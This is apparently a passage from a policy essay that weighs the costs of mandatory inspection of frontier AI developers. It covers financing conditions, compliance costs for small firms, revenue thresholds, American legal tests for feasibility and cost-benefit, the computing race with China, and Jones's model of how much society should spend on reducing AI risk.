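Developers chose past cost increases because the extra spending bought better models, whereas inspection doesn't. Suppose a project costs $10 billion and has an expected return of $13 billion. If spending on a better model doubles both figures, the expected profit doubles from $3 billion to $6 billion. If inspection doubles the cost and the expected return stays at $13 billion, the developer can expect to lose $7 billion. Costs grow at the same rate in both cases, so we can't tell from the growth rate alone whether an inspected project would be profitable.

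I think the objection is right that past growth doesn't show a doubling of costs would be harmless. But past growth does show that leading developers could raise twice the money in less than a year and manage a project twice the size. That is evidence that they could finance inspection, at least while investors expect the returns to keep growing.

The loss can also be measured as a delay in capability. A developer with a fixed budget and a multiplier of 2 can buy only half as much of everything, including computing. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, or doubles every 5.2 months. The developer would therefore reach any given model size about five months later than without the rule. With a multiplier of 1.35, the delay would be a little over two months. A project that finishes a few months late is still feasible, though it may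 earn much less if a rival finishes first.

### Tighter borrowing in late 2026

In August 2026, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* concluded that financing was unlikely to be the factor limiting frontier computing in the near term. It based this on the case of Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion. Lenders then committed $34.5 billion for chips and about $15.2 billion for five data centres.

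The chip maker Broadcom promised lenders that it would cover part of their losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying, and Google gave similar support for the data centres. Most of the debt with Broadcom's support pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without it pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also repaid last.

Credit became harder to get in the autumn. Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* reported on 9 November that some lenders were reluctant to finance new projects, even ones backed by Anthropic or Google. According to Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026), the best-rated data-centre bonds paid about 7%, up from less than 5% at the start of the year. At least 18 riskier financings had yields of 10% or more.

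Two extra percentage points of interest on another $50 billion of debt would cost $1 billion a year. That is about seven times the $147 million estimated earlier for paperwork, supervisors and tests at Anthropic, and nearly three times the cost of one inspector per ten employees at The Future Society's daily rate. If developers can afford that increase, they can also afford most versions of inspection.

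Some projects may not be able to absorb either. 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* describes data-centre projects that need a return of 12% and face borrowing costs close to that. A $1 billion project that earns 12% and borrows the whole sum at 11% has $10 million a year left over. A new annual cost of 1% of the project's value would use all of it. A data-centre builder would not normally pay for inspections of AI models, but a developer that had to pay for them might offer less rent. Almost any new cost can stop a project this close to breaking even, and its backers can then truthfully say that the most recent cost stopped it.

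So far the squeeze has mainly affected weaker borrowers. The largest cloud companies had issued $296 billion of bonds by November, more than Goldman Sachs had forecast for the whole year, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back*. Two weeks after the sharp fall in technology shares, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the original range of $70 to $78. It sold 1.127 billion shares, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the offering closed, raising about $94 billion in addition to $26 billion from a private sale. Money is clearly not the binding constraint on Anthropic, but a regulator can't assume the same about a company with a shorter record and without backing from a company like Broadcom or Google.

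### New entrants and fixed costs

The $25 million a year that Scott Alexander allowed for safety tests would have been about 0.4% of Anthropic's development spending in 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply that Minimax spent about $250 million a year on staff and development computing, and Z.ai about $510 million. The same tests would have cost Minimax 10% of its development budget and Z.ai 5%.

If inspectors are assigned in proportion to staff, a small team needs fewer of them. Staff made up 25% of development spending at Minimax and 28% at Z.ai. One inspector per employee at equal pay would multiply that spending by 1.25 and 1.28 respectively, slightly less than Anthropic's 1.35. The wages of Hibbard's embedded inspectors might therefore burden small developers no more than large ones. The fixed parts of a regime, such as a standard set of tests or a written safety framework, put small developers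 at a disadvantage.

Wu and Liu ran PerceptIn, a start-up that supplied small self-driving vehicles in the United States, Europe and Asia. In *Compliance Costs of AI Technology Commercialization* (2023), they report that compliance cost the company $344,000 per deployment on average, compared with about $150,000 for research and development. If those were the only costs, compliance would have multiplied the cost of a deployment by 3.3.

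PerceptIn budgeted $10,000 and 20 days of staff time for dealing with regulators on one pilot in a European city. The city asked for a plan to reduce risks in 40 different scenarios, and each answer from the engineers led to more questions. The process took 400 days of staff time and cost $200,000. In China, where no testing standards existed, the company spent $25,000 a month on a site to test its vehicles and demonstrate them to officials. In Japan, preparing the project and winning the government's confidence took more than two years and cost $500,000.

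Wu was PerceptIn's chief operating officer and Liu its chief executive, so they had an interest in showing that the rules were a burden. They also recommend a new kind of business that would handle compliance for start-ups. Their total includes costs that others might not count, since part of the $500,000 spent in Japan paid for a marketing campaign. PerceptIn also had to satisfy different officials for each deployment, whereas an AI developer can release one model in many places. Self-driving vehicles can injure people in the street, so a city had good reason to ask about 40 scenarios.

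PerceptIn's experience in Europe is still relevant to Hibbard's licence, which would also require engineers to keep answering questions until an official was satisfied. The company's estimate was wrong by a factor of 20 because nobody had said what would be enough to satisfy officials. Wu and Liu blame the lack of a standard process and propose an agency like the FDA to set one, so they object more to unpredictable regulation than to regulation itself.

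One simulation uses invented figures to compare how a fixed cost affects companies of different sizes. A start-up with $2 million in revenue and a company with $20 million each pay $200,000 in fixed compliance costs. When that cost triples, the start-up's operating margin falls from 13% to −7%, while the larger company's falls only from 22% to 20%, because the extra $400,000 is 20% of the start-up's revenue but only 2% of the larger company's.

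### Size thresholds

American lawmakers have mostly dealt with this problem by exempting small companies. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, including the revenue of affiliated companies. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, such as publishing a report with each new model. New York's RAISE Act also uses a $500 million revenue threshold. The July text of the FRONTIER Act combines a revenue threshold with its $10 billion spending threshold.

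In 2025, Minimax's annualized revenue was about $70 million, one-seventh of California's threshold. An American company with that revenue would avoid the law's main duties even if it trained a frontier model. A revenue threshold therefore protects new companies, but it also means less oversight of what they build.

A revenue threshold can also discourage companies from growing past it. Suppose that crossing $500 million in annual revenue costs a company $25 million a year in new duties, and that it keeps 40 cents of each extra dollar of revenue, which was Anthropic's gross margin in 2025. It would need about $62 million more in annual revenue to cover the new cost. A company that grows slowly might well stay below the threshold, or sell itself to a larger one. If its revenue were tripling every year, its annual revenue would grow by $62 million in about six weeks, so the threshold would hardly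 affect it. Companies trying to catch up with the frontier are much more likely to be growing quickly.

Companies can more easily avoid a spending threshold, because they decide how much they spend. But a developer that stayed just below the FRONTIER Act's threshold would spend about $3.3 billion a year, a tenth of Anthropic's rate in September 2026. It would give up any chance of reaching the frontier to avoid regulatory costs of perhaps 1% of its budget. The price of computing power keeps out far more new developers than these thresholds do.

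Hibbard's threshold offers no such protection because it depends on a machine's speed, not its owner's revenue. A new company would have to pay for inspection before it had anything to sell. Legislators could reduce this burden by charging fees in proportion to spending, for example by setting the inspection budget at 1% of spending on computing.

### The legal test from the cotton dust case

American workplace safety law defines feasibility in a way that separates most of these meanings. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires the government to protect workers from toxic materials "to the extent feasible". In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set limits on cotton dust in textile mills. The dust causes byssinosis, or brown lung, which had severely disabled at least 35,000 current and former mill workers. The industry sued, arguing that OSHA had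 to show a reasonable relationship between the limits' costs and benefits.

The Supreme Court rejected that argument five to three in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981). Justice Brennan's opinion held that "feasible" means "capable of being done". Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it chose that word, so OSHA did not have to weigh them again.

The industry estimated that the rule would cost $2.5 billion and said it would price American textiles out of the world market, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *High court bucks Reagan policy in cotton-dust ruling*. OSHA estimated the cost at $656.5 million. The Court accepted that OSHA's figure was imprecise, partly because the industry had not shared all its data. It was partly reassured by a study that found even a stricter rule, costing $2.7 billion, would not seriously threaten the industry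 as a whole.

The study looked at whether mills could raise the money, whether they would stay profitable, and how much they would have to raise prices. If the mills could not raise prices at all under the stricter rule, returns would turn negative in one of six yarn-making operations and fall to between 1.4% and 3.9% in the others, from an average of 4.1% before the rule. Smaller companies would find it hardest to borrow. OSHA expected some marginal employers to close, but the Court still upheld the agency's finding that the actual rule was feasible.

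Under this test, a rule can be feasible even if it lowers profits or causes some companies to fail. A rule is infeasible if nobody has the technology to meet it, which is why OSHA refused the unions' request for a limit half as high in yarn-making. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a rule is feasible if it threatens the long-term profitability and competitiveness of a whole industry, because the facts did not raise that question.

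The decision interprets one statute and would not bind a court reading an AI law, but Congress could borrow the test. Most of the inspection regimes considered so far would pass it on cost, since a multiplier of 1.03 or even 1.35 would probably leave the leading developers able to raise money and expect a profit. Deciding what counts as the industry would be harder, because there are so few frontier developers. If two of five gave up, the industry would lose 40% of its members, whereas hundreds of mills remain when a few small ones close. A legislature that adopted the test would have to say how many developers must survive.

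Technology would be a bigger obstacle to Hibbard's licence than cost. The licence would require designers to convince an inspector that their model is safe. If nobody knows how to demonstrate that for a frontier model, this is not "capable of being done", however much they spend. The 1970 Act also has a provision relevant to the shortage of inspectors. An employer that can't find the professional or technical staff it needs to comply can get a temporary exemption for up to a year, renewable at most twice. Congress excluded economic hardship as a ground for this exemption, but made small businesses eligible for government loans to meet the new standards.

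## Competition with developers who are not inspected

A developer that can afford inspection might still lose to one that avoids it. This would happen if the rule delayed the inspected developer by more than its lead over the rival, so that the rival reached some decisive level of ability first. The size of the cost alone therefore does not determine who wins, since even a short delay can change the outcome of a close race.

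A rule that covers every leading American developer barely changes the competition among them, since they all pay for inspection. The argument that inspection puts a developer at a disadvantage therefore depends on a rival that doesn't pay. This could be an American company that breaks the law or a foreign company outside its reach. The American government can search, fine or close the American company, but it has mainly export controls and diplomacy to use against the foreign one.

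### Evasion at home

Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, argued that unlicensed projects would move more slowly because they would have to hide their large computers, skilled designers and network use. He also expected licensed projects to receive public resources, and cited the American defence budget, then $400 billion a year, to show what the government could afford.

The largest projects are still difficult to hide. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that frontier training needs huge, visible data centres and a regular supply of new chips from very few manufacturers. He expected that the largest training runs of 2030 could use 5 gigawatts of electricity, as much as a city of a million people. Governments could require reports on large data centres and block bulk chip sales to developers that refuse oversight.

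A training run of 10^26 operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, is easier to hide. It needs about 32,000 chips for three months. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw about 44 megawatts, a normal load for a data centre. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, describe meters that could detect training because it makes the power use of many chips rise and fall together. They warn that an operator might disguise this pattern, and that most promising verification technologies are not yet working prototypes.

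Better algorithms make it easier over time to hide a training run. If they cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, a model that needs 32,000 chips now would need about 3,500 in two years and 400 in four. Belfield concedes that significant algorithmic improvements, or advances in spreading training across many sites, would weaken the case for his proposals. But licensed developers can use better algorithms too. An evader with a few thousand chips could match an old model, but keeping up with Anthropic would require hiding enough computing for dozens of large runs a year. Hibbard's first reply therefore still holds for the race to the frontier, but not for stopping someone from building a dangerous model a few years later.

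A company could also break the rule openly and pay the fine. One inspector for every ten employees would cost Anthropic about $350 million a year at The Future Society's daily rate, or $690 million at the company's average staff cost. The maximum fine in the July text of the FRONTIER Act comes to $365 million a year. A law that required embedded inspectors would need a heavier penalty, or the power to stop a project, to make breaking the rule unprofitable.

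Governments have not provided the public resources that Hibbard expected. The 2003 defence budget was about 12 times Anthropic's development spending at its September 2026 rate, but private investors still fund the leading projects. Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and companies train frontier models together at secure sites, which is close to Hibbard's federal project. Fist and colleagues suggest the smaller step of using government contracts to subsidise computing for developers' safety teams.

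Hibbard wrote less about foreign rivals. He called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem", and hoped that non-democracies would gradually disappear and that richer democracies would build safe AI first. The first hope looks optimistic now. Today's version of the argument from wealth is a claim about who has the most chips.

### What a higher cost does to a computing lead

In a December 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander calculated how much safety laws would reduce the United States' AI lead over China. The United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China, so it could train a model ten times larger. If safety laws add 2% to the cost of training, the same budget buys a model about 9.8 times larger (10 / 1.02). In general, a cost multiplier of M reduces a lead of L to L / M.

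Alexander also imagined a critic who thinks there will be ten rules, each adding 10% to the cost. He didn't work out the result, but ten such rules would double the cost and leave a fivefold lead. One inspector per designer would raise Anthropic's costs by 35% and leave a 7.4-fold lead.

Halving a developer's computing lead does not halve its lead in time, because each step up in ability takes several times more computing than the last. Alexander estimated that a tenfold computing lead is worth one to two years. At that rate, a 2% increase in costs would shorten the lead by three to six days, and a doubling of costs would shorten it by about four to seven months.

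The calculation assumes that money limits how much computing a developer can use. For Anthropic the limit has been chips, so inspectors' wages would not shrink its models. But if inspectors used 10% of its chips, a tenfold lead in computing would fall to ninefold.

Alexander's main comparison was with chip exports. He cited projections for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, which also published the report by Fist and colleagues. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China that year. Smuggling at the usual rate would reduce the ratio to ten, and selling China advanced chips would reduce it to about 1.7. The first reduction is equivalent to a cost multiplier of 3.1, and the second to a multiplier of 5.9. Even one inspector for every designer would reduce the American advantage much less than either.

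These projections cover one year's additions rather than all the chips each country has. Events have also differed from the last scenario. Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, but China has in effect blocked imports to encourage companies to buy domestic chips, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. A government worried about its lead could strengthen the bureau that fights chip smuggling instead of giving up inspection. Alexander put the American bureau's budget at about $50 million a year, one-seventh of the lower estimate for putting one inspector among every ten Anthropic employees.

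### The lead over China in late 2026

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from about six to nine months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an average of about seven months from Epoch AI. It adds two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models private for a while, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Fist and colleagues give about eight months, and the Hoover Institution's *America and China* gives six to nine.

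Estimates of the computing lead vary more. The Hoover Institution puts American capacity at seven times China's, and Fist and colleagues put it at ten times, while ChinaTalk reports a 16-fold lead for the top American laboratories over the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold lead should be worth about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of computing is worth a little over three months. The table uses that rate.

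| Oversight | Cost multiplier | A tenfold lead becomes | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander's 2% | 1.02 | 9.8-fold | 3 days |
| 1 inspector per 10 designers | 1.03 | 9.7-fold | 4 days |
| 1 inspector per designer | 1.35 | 7.4-fold | 1.4 months |
| 1 inspector per designer, 10% friction, computing waits | 1.50 | 6.7-fold | 1.9 months |
| Any rule that doubles the cost | 2 | 5-fold | 3¼ months |
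| 45 inspectors per engineer | 17 | 0.6-fold | 13 months |

One inspector per designer would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead, and doubling costs would use up nearly half. At the slow end of Alexander's range, though, doubling costs would cause a seven-month delay, as long as the lead itself. A rule that expensive could plausibly let China catch up, but an increase of a few per cent could not be enough on its own.

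China is only about seven months behind the United States in AI, largely because its developers learn from American work. One method is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Chinese companies can also copy methods that American companies have already proved and wait for training materials to become cheaper. ChinaTalk estimates that without such help they would be 13 to 14 months behind.

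tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the useful number is what the gap would be if the United States slowed down. Suppose Chinese developers stay seven months behind only by copying. If inspection delayed American models by four months, the Chinese would have to wait four months longer for models to copy, and the gap would stay at seven. Their independent progress would start to close it only once the American delay passed six or seven months. In practice Chinese developers combine copying with their own research, so they would probably gain something from a four-month delay, but less than four months. ChinaTalk likewise expects limits on American developers' computing or methods to cost part of the lead but probably not all of it.

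Requiring a licence to train a model puts more of the American lead at risk than requiring one only to release it, because a training licence slows the American developer's own progress. If a developer needs permission only to release a model, as under the MONITOR Act, it can keep using the model internally while it waits, and Chinese companies have to wait longer to copy it. According to ChinaTalk, such delays would preserve the true gap between American and Chinese developers and might even widen it.

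New export controls may widen the gap anyway. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for certain overseas data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already renting to them have until 17 February to get permission. The developer Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Better defences against distillation have already helped to delay the next large model from Moonshot's rival Z.ai. The headline of Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (2026) gives a possible gap of up to nine months.

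China gets nearly a quarter of its AI computing through remote access, according to figures in the Hindustan Times. If it lost all of that access, a tenfold American lead would grow to about 13-fold. Having one inspector per designer would then bring the lead back to roughly tenfold.

China may not lose that much. Its largest technology companies have stockpiled Nvidia chips, and middlemen may find computing to rent in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan. In September, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were gaining ground by using computing more efficiently. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs. Alexander expects China to compete seriously on computing by about 2035 and probably to move ahead after that. An inspection rule that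 hardly affects the race today could affect it much more then.

### Speed, and AI that improves itself

Rohit Krishnan replied on Strange Loop Canon that Alexander had measured the wrong thing, because speed matters more than cost. He argued that this would be especially true if AI starts to improve itself, since a small delay could then decide who gets far ahead. He also doubted that China would remain content to follow. Its government has often moved capital quickly into industries it considers strategic, and could do the same if it came to believe in superintelligence.

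Krishnan named five unknowns, including the speed of AI's takeoff, how much regulation slows developers, and how long China needs to catch up. With four possible values each, they produce 1,024 combinations. He asked Claude to assign probabilities to them, but did not present the results as accurate. In his decision tree, regulation leads to disaster if AI improves itself, the race is close, and the rules meaningfully slow American developers. If the United States has a durable lead, a six-month delay might be fine.

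Lost working time builds up, unlike a fixed cost. If oversight takes a fraction f of working time, a milestone T months away is delayed by T × f / (1 − f) months. A milestone two years away is delayed by about a week if oversight takes 1% of working time, 2.7 months if it takes 10%, and eight months if it takes 25%. The eight-month delay would be enough to lose a seven-month lead if the rival keeps its previous pace.

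A faster takeoff makes each month of lead more valuable, as Krishnan says, but it also leaves less time for delays from friction to accumulate. If the milestone were only one year away, 25% friction would delay the leader by four months, and the leader would still arrive first. Krishnan's objection is therefore most serious for heavy inspection over several years, when China also has longer to catch up. It matters little for supervisors who take up 1% of designers' time.

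The computing lead may also offset some friction. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing of a Chinese counterpart. If their models were equally capable, the American laboratory could do research about 1.9 times faster, because it could run more experiments and AI researchers at once. Friction would have to reach 47% before the two worked at the same speed. This advantage would shrink if China pooled its companies' computing while American companies continued to work separately. A reader of Krishnan's post commented that the first developer to reach self-improvement might not win, since one that started a few months later could improve faster.

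Inspectors could also protect the lead by finding weaknesses in a developer's security. Fist and colleagues note that well-resourced states can already steal AI models, and one theft could erase seven months of lead, twice the loss the table gives for a doubling of costs. But every inspector with access to a model is another person a spy could recruit, so the effect on security depends on how the inspectors work.

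People also disagree about how much of its lead a country should be willing to give up. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. By that standard, even a delay of a few weeks is a serious loss. Dario Amodei, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, thinks democracies can slow down by as much as their lead allows. One inspector per designer would meet Amodei's standard, since it would use up 1.4 months of a lead of about seven. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and found that nobody had a clear answer, so critics can keep rejecting oversight however far ahead the United States gets.

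### Putting the cost on both sides

If the United States and China agreed to inspect their developers, the American lead would shrink less than if only the United States did so. If inspection multiplies American costs by M and Chinese costs by N, a lead of L becomes L × N / M, so equal multipliers leave it unchanged. One inspector per employee would raise costs by a slightly smaller proportion at Minimax and Z.ai than at Anthropic, so a tenfold American lead would fall to about 9.4-fold under a shared rule, compared with 7.4-fold if only American developers paid.

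Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The new agency would set safety standards, check that countries and companies followed them, and help spread the benefits of AI. It could begin by comparing developers' published policies with independent findings. Later it could monitor data centres remotely, using cryptography to keep the work secret, and eventually send inspectors.

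A separate Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to join, because those without approved oversight could not import large numbers of the most advanced chips. It would need only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which dominate the chip supply chain. Belfield wants to prevent "compute havens", countries that attract developers by not inspecting them.

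However, he thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without China, because of general hostility between the two powers, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency would stop developers from escaping inspection by moving to an allied country. Chinese developers would have fewer chips but would still not bear the cost of inspection. The agency would also take time to develop. The IAEA was founded in 1957, but governments didn't agree on its model for inspections until the early 1970s.

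China could gain from some treaties even if both sides obeyed them. Alexander notes that the United States is mostly building AI while China is still developing the chips to do so. If a treaty stopped both from building AI, China could use the time to improve its chips and would be in a stronger position when the treaty ended. Shared inspection would give China less of this advantage than a ban, since American developers could continue working.

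The two governments began to discuss the subject in 2026, though an agreement to inspect each other's developers would be a much larger step. Before a dialogue planned for September, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged them to agree on a way to define urgent safety concerns and to share research. AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026) argued that Washington needed to make a serious effort to secure Chinese restraint in return for its own. The United States announced a bilateral dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's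 *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

Fist and colleagues recommend using the dialogue to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of checking compliance. Each side would need confidence that the other had no large undeclared data centres. Because a deal may come before the verification technology is ready, Fist and colleagues want intelligence agencies to look for such sites with satellite images, infrared sensors and records of chip sales. Sales records would reveal less as China made more of its own chips.

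Companies may resist foreign inspectors too. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Belfield suggests that inspectors visit only large data centres and check randomly chosen chips to make sure nobody has tampered with the monitoring equipment.

Such visits could show how much computing a country uses, but not whether its designers have to convince an inspector before they proceed. Hibbard's licence would therefore be much harder to enforce by treaty than a limit on computing. A government could place inspectors in every design team and quietly tell them to approve everything, so its developers would appear to comply while avoiding most of the delay.

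## Whether the cost is worth paying for safety

The last premise of the infeasibility argument is that a high enough cost settles the question against oversight. President Trump made a similar claim in September 2026, after the heads of the leading AI companies had called for a slowdown, writing that strong regulation would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Most forms of inspection would not bankrupt a leading developer, but a rule that developers can afford may still cost more than it is worth. Whether it does depends on how much harm the inspections prevent and how the law requires regulators to treat cost.

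### Three rules for treating cost

Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, directs American agencies to adopt a regulation only if its benefits justify its costs. A White House office reviews the agencies' calculations for major rules. The order allows for benefits that are hard to measure, and agencies often describe these in words. Cass Sunstein, who once ran that office, has suggested that courts would accept a rule costing $600 million to prevent a financial crisis even if the agency put no figure on its benefits.

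Courts do object when an agency ignores cost altogether under a law that calls for weighing it. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court considered limits on power-plant mercury emissions that would cost $9.6 billion a year. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could quantify only $4–6 million a year in direct benefits, though it counted tens of billions more from cutting other pollutants at the same time. The law required the agency to regulate if it found this "appropriate", and the Court held that the agency could not make that finding without considering cost.

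The British rule is more favourable to safety. Employers must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", or to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), about a miner who died when the side of an unsupported tunnel fell on him. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Employers may therefore have to take a precaution even when it costs more than its benefit is worth. British regulators have no fixed figure for gross disproportion. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the 1980s, they suggested that costs could reach about three times the benefits for risks to workers, and up to ten times for high risks to the public.

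Under British law, a company accused of breaking this duty has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. This resembles the burden of proof in Hibbard's licence. Regulators also disregard whether the company can afford the precaution, so a poor developer would have to meet the same standard as a rich one.

The third rule requires a level of safety regardless of cost. Under the Atomic Energy Act, nuclear plants must provide "adequate protection" of the public. A federal appeals court ruled in 1987 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires, but may consider it for improvements beyond that level. In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, the NRC ordered every plant to prepare for a long loss of power, with equipment such as portable pumps. The NRC deemed the order necessary for adequate protection, so it did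 not have to show that the benefits justified the expense.

American air quality standards follow the same rule. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to set limits "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. Industry groups argued that the agency should have considered cost when it tightened the limits on ozone and fine particles in 1997. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001). Justice Scalia wrote both this opinion and the one in the mercury case, where the result differed because Congress had used different words.

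A standard set without considering cost doesn't have to eliminate all risk. "Requisite" means enough and no more, and someone still has to decide how much is enough. States may also consider cost when they choose how to meet the air quality limits. The cotton dust case falls between the second and third rules because "feasible" removes the comparison of costs with benefits but still limits what the industry must bear.

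The wording of an AI law would therefore determine which rule applies. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would judge whether a developer's plan keeps the risk of catastrophe acceptably low, which is closest to the third rule. WLRN reports that the bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked the Senate for binding safety standards set by the government rather than the companies. Their letter doesn't mention cost.

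An order Trump signed in January 2025 adds a test unlike the other three. It requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they propose a new one, and to keep the total cost of new rules, minus the savings from repeals, below zero. Under this test a high cost can block a rule however large its benefits, as the fourth premise implies. Congress could still pass a law requiring inspection, because the order binds only agencies.

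### The break-even reduction in risk

Suppose inspection costs C a year, an accident would cause a loss of L, and inspection lowers the yearly chance of the accident by R. Inspection is worth its cost under the first rule if:

R × L > C

The break-even reduction is C / L. Suppose a developer pays $500 million a year for inspectors, which is between the earlier low and high estimates for one inspector per ten Anthropic employees. If the accident would cost $1 trillion, inspection breaks even when it lowers the yearly chance of the accident by 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000.

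American agencies typically value a life at $10 million, so $1 trillion is equivalent to 100,000 deaths. It is also close to what the Covid-19 pandemic cost the American economy in lost activity, nearly 4% of a GDP of about $21 trillion.

Smaller accidents can't justify the same spending. The two 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion. To pay for itself, a $500 million programme would have to lower the yearly chance of a loss that size by 2.5 percentage points. For a $1 billion loss, the reduction would have to be 50 points. The case for expensive inspection therefore depends on very large accidents, which nobody has observed.

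More inspectors also have to prevent more harm to justify their cost. One inspector for every ten employees at five companies of Anthropic's size would cost about $1.75 billion a year at The Future Society's rate, and would break even by cutting the annual chance of a $1 trillion accident by 0.175 percentage points. One for every employee would cost $17.5 billion a year and need to cut it by 1.75 points. Someone who thinks such an accident has a 1% chance each year should reject the larger programme, since even infallible inspectors couldn't cut the risk by more than 1 point.

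### The same inspections under each rule

The table applies the three rules to the $500 million programme and the $1 trillion accident. In the calculation for the second rule, a cost is grossly disproportionate if it is more than three times the benefit. The calculation for the third assumes that Congress has limited the chance of the accident to 0.1% a year and that developers have no cheaper way to meet that limit.

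| Yearly chance without inspection | With inspection | Value of the reduction | Weigh cost against benefit | Unless grossly disproportionate | Maximum of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30% | 0.20% | $1 billion | Required | Required | Not enough |
| 0.30% | 0.27% | $300 million | Not required | Required | Not enough |
| 0.30% | 0.299% | $10 million | Not required | Not required | Not enough |
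| 0.12% | 0.09% | $300 million | Not required | Required | Required |
| 0.08% | 0.05% | $300 million | Not required | Required | Not required |

The first two rules depend on how much risk inspection removes. The British rule lowers the risk reduction needed to break even from 0.05 points to about 0.017, or to 0.005 if a regulator accepts costs of up to ten times the benefit. The third rule depends on how much risk remains. In the first three rows, the developer would have to do more than accept inspectors, and would have to stop if nothing else worked.

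British regulators also treat a risk above a certain limit as unacceptable, almost regardless of what it would cost to reduce. The Health and Safety Executive suggested in 2001 that an accident killing 50 or more people should count as intolerable if its chance of happening is above 1 in 5,000 a year. A 0.30% chance is 15 times that. If an AI accident with a 0.30% chance of happening could kill 100,000 people, a British regulator would probably judge the risk unacceptable without comparing costs and benefits.

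Given his estimate of the risk, Hibbard could have supported inspection under any of the three rules, provided the inspectors were effective. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million a year could reject a $500 million programme under all three. For most estimates in between, the answer depends on the rule, and a high cost alone doesn't show whether the programme is worth funding.

### Jones's estimate of how much to spend

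In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value of a life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than America's annual GDP per person of about $85,000.

In the model, a typical person divides income y between consumption and spending on safety, x. AI may kill everyone at the end of a period of about ten years. The person chooses x to get the most from:

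u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u is the satisfaction from consuming today, V is the value of life after the period, and β discounts the future. The risk of extinction, δ, falls as spending rises:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−ax)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a share φ of that risk, and the parameter *a* measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and φ at one half, and assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. The model gives no weight to future generations and treats AI's arrival as certain.

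| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Extinction risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Extinction risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Danger arrives after 20 years instead of ten | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

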